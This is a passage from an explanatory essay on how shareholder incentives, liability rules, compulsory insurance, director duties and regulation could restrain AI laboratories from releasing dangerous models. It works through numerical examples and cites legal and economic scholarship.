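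The bank's share price would still rise. Investors do better to keep their shares, because selling would give up the gain from the bank without preventing the damage to the rest of their portfolios. A high share price therefore doesn't show that shareholders approve of the risk. But managers whose pay depends on the share price have a reason to take the risk, and so do activist investors with large stakes in that one bank.

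Fund managers also have little reason to intervene. Clients judge them against other funds, which would suffer from the same crisis. If one fund persuaded a bank to be careful, its rivals would benefit just as much, but it alone would pay for the effort. Armour and Gordon therefore doubted that shareholder votes would be enough to limit banks' risk-taking.

They also argue that the bank studies support their theory, because concentrated owners, who care mainly about one bank's shares, may have gained most from weak protection of managers. That could explain some of the findings, including Laeven and Levine's. This explanation fits less well with the finding on institutional investors, most of whom were diversified. The institutions may not have seen the crisis coming, in which case they could be just as mistaken about AI.

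A laboratory's shares could also rise on a decision that some of its shareholders oppose. Suppose a disaster would kill one person in ten. An investor with $100,000 in the laboratory's shares gains about $6,700 on average if the model comes out now, but faces an extra 0.3 per cent chance of dying. American government agencies usually value avoiding such a risk at more than $30,000, so a small investor should prefer a delay. But the shares could still rise, because selling them would not make the investor any safer. On the same crude arithmetic, a founder with $20 billion in shares would gain more than $1.3 billion from the release and face the same extra risk of dying.

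#### Rivals and company law

Kahan and Rock (2023) note that if one company becomes more careful, a competitor may take over the business it gives up and cause the same harm. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, delay prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. The index fund would then prefer delay only if listed companies bore more than about 56 per cent of the outside loss. A fund that owned shares in several laboratories could ask them all to slow down, but ECGI's *The Battle for Investor Influence* lists competition law and investors' legal duties to their own clients among the barriers to this kind of action.

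Kahan and Rock add that company law expects directors to serve their own company, not the other companies their shareholders own. This duty may be less of an obstacle at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose directors must also consider a public purpose. Enriques and Romano would change the law for companies that are central to the economy, so that diversified shareholders could use their influence to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Other companies would continue to maximise their own value. The leading laboratories could well count as central, but their investors would first need enough votes to have any influence.

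The climate campaigns that inspired the theory have a mixed record. By 2019, 360 investors with $34 trillion in assets had joined Climate Action 100+, which asked companies to set emissions targets. But Friedman, who wants similar investors to restrain AI, calls earlier climate coalitions failures and says their pledges seemed to come at the expense of returns. Gosling (2025), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, questions whether limiting global warming to 1.5°C would be the best financial outcome for a diversified portfolio. The value of an AI delay to such a portfolio is at least as hard to estimate, because investors would also give up the gains that other companies might make from using the technology.

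### Making someone else pay

If owners ignore losses beyond the company's assets, one remedy is to make them or someone else responsible for those losses. The table shows what the hypothetical laboratory's owners would expect to get from releasing now under several rules. They still get 100 if they delay.

| Rule | Owners' average from releasing now | Their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limited liability | 106.7 | Release |
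| Owners pay another 100 after a disaster | 103.7 | Release |
| Owners pay another 300 after a disaster | 97.7 | Delay |
| Company pays 25 after each smaller accident | 99.2 | Delay |
| Company must insure the full 2,000 at a fair price | 46.7 | Delay |

A second payment of 100 is roughly what double liability required of American bank shareholders. It would not change the owners' decision here because the possible harm is so much larger than the company's value. To change that decision, the owners would have to expect to pay more than about 223 on top of their investment, and someone would have to collect the money from shareholders around the world.

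Shavell considered extending a company's liability to other parties, such as its parent. This works best when those parties have their own money and can control what the company does. Alphabet meets both conditions for its own AI laboratory. Amazon and Google have the money, but as outside investors they have little formal control over Anthropic. Making them liable might lead them to demand more control or stop investing, and neither would necessarily make the laboratory safer. Lawmakers could also require all the leading laboratories to share any damages that one of them couldn't pay, which would give each a reason to watch the others.

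The fourth rule is a simple form of punitive damages. It assumes a 30 per cent chance of a smaller accident that reveals how dangerous the model is but leaves the company able to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) wants legislatures to announce in advance that such damages will be available, and to put some of the money into an AI safety fund. As an article in Noema explains, once the harm is enough to bankrupt a company, its owners have no further financial reason to care how much worse it gets, so the law has to punish the risk while the company can still pay.

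This depends on smaller accidents happening first and on courts recognising what they show. If the first serious accident is the disaster, punitive damages come too late. Weil accepts that liability after the event has limits, but in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* he still prefers it to an approach that relies mainly on regulation. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see liability as filling the gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil argues that liability deals directly with the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

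### Insurance that laboratories must buy

Insurance replaces a loss that a company could never pay with a regular premium it can afford. In the example, a fair premium for insuring the full outside loss is 60. Paying it would lower the owners' average from releasing now to 46.7, the same as the total for everyone, so their interests would match the public's.

A laboratory wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. Even in the version where the company could otherwise carry on, it can lose at most 110 of the 2,000, so about 95 per cent of the premium would cover losses it would never have borne. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues for making insurance a legal requirement for the same reason.

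Compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if insurers can't see how much care it takes. In Shavell's model, a company with full insurance at a fixed price takes no care, because the insurer pays for everything. Without insurance, it would take at least some care to protect its own assets. In a 2005 paper, Shavell again found that insurance requirements tend to weaken care when insurers can't observe it. An AI insurer would therefore need access to a laboratory's tests and security, and staff who could understand them.

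*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on the rules for nuclear power to propose that developers be strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, and for events that could easily have become catastrophic. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit, and would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter regulation.

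Liability might still persuade owners to delay even if it is limited. In the example, insurance for 250 would cost 7.5, which is enough to make them delay. The limit matters much more in a race. If delay would leave the company worth only 60, the owners would wait only if the company had to buy insurance for more than about 1,557.

Private insurers might be unable to cover the largest risks. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure them and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk. A scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers by comparing each expert's answers with their predictions of the others' answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

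With a fee, the developer pays before a disaster, while it still has money. This matters for a catastrophe after which nobody could collect anything. But whether the fee deters a dangerous release depends heavily on the estimated chance of disaster. If the experts in the example put that chance at 0.3 per cent when it was really 3 per cent, the fee would be only 6, and the owners would release the model.

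### Safety duties and regulation

Another approach is to change the duties of directors and executives. Armour and Gordon suggest that directors of banks whose failure would endanger the financial system should be liable for negligent oversight of risk. Executives would have to disclose major risks to an independent committee of the board. If they hid a risk, or the committee didn't review it properly, they could lose the share-based pay they had gained from it. Shareholders could sue on the company's behalf after a large loss, even if the company survived.

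At a laboratory, this would give executives more reason to listen to their safety staff. But the legal claim requires a loss to the company, so it might do nothing about a model that harmed outsiders and remained profitable. Delaware companies can also excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the law would have to change. Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of their solution.

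In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Carter (2026) proposes a new type of Delaware company with two boards, on the German model. One would manage the business and the other would oversee the technology. An AI system would have to pass checks during development, and the boards' duties would be legally enforceable. This goes further than a voluntary safety committee. The proposal's effect would still depend on who could appoint and remove the second board, and on whether a laboratory could avoid the rules by choosing another legal form. Musk's xAI became an ordinary company after about a year as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, according to Gadinis (2026).

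Tallarita thinks that no board can handle the worst risks and that governments will have to take on the task, as reported in Hinks (2023), *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'*. Unlike liability, a rule against releasing an untested model works even if the company could never pay for the harm. But the regulator must know which precautions to require, as Shavell noted. A company that follows the rules also doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may still do too much of something dangerous. Shavell thought a combination of remedies would probably work best.

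Shareholder pressure can also weaken regulation. Armour and Gordon argue that the cheapest way for a company to raise its share price may be to lobby for looser rules, as banks did. Diversified investors could oppose such lobbying without judging when a particular model is safe to release. In 2018, 74 investors asked 14 high-emission companies to disclose their lobbying spending, according to Condon. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, reports that two years later most votes at Chevron's annual meeting supported a resolution to bring its lobbying into line with the Paris climate agreement. However, Armour and Gordon found little evidence that fund managers had lobbied together for stricter limits on banks after the financial crisis, even though the crisis had just hurt their portfolios.
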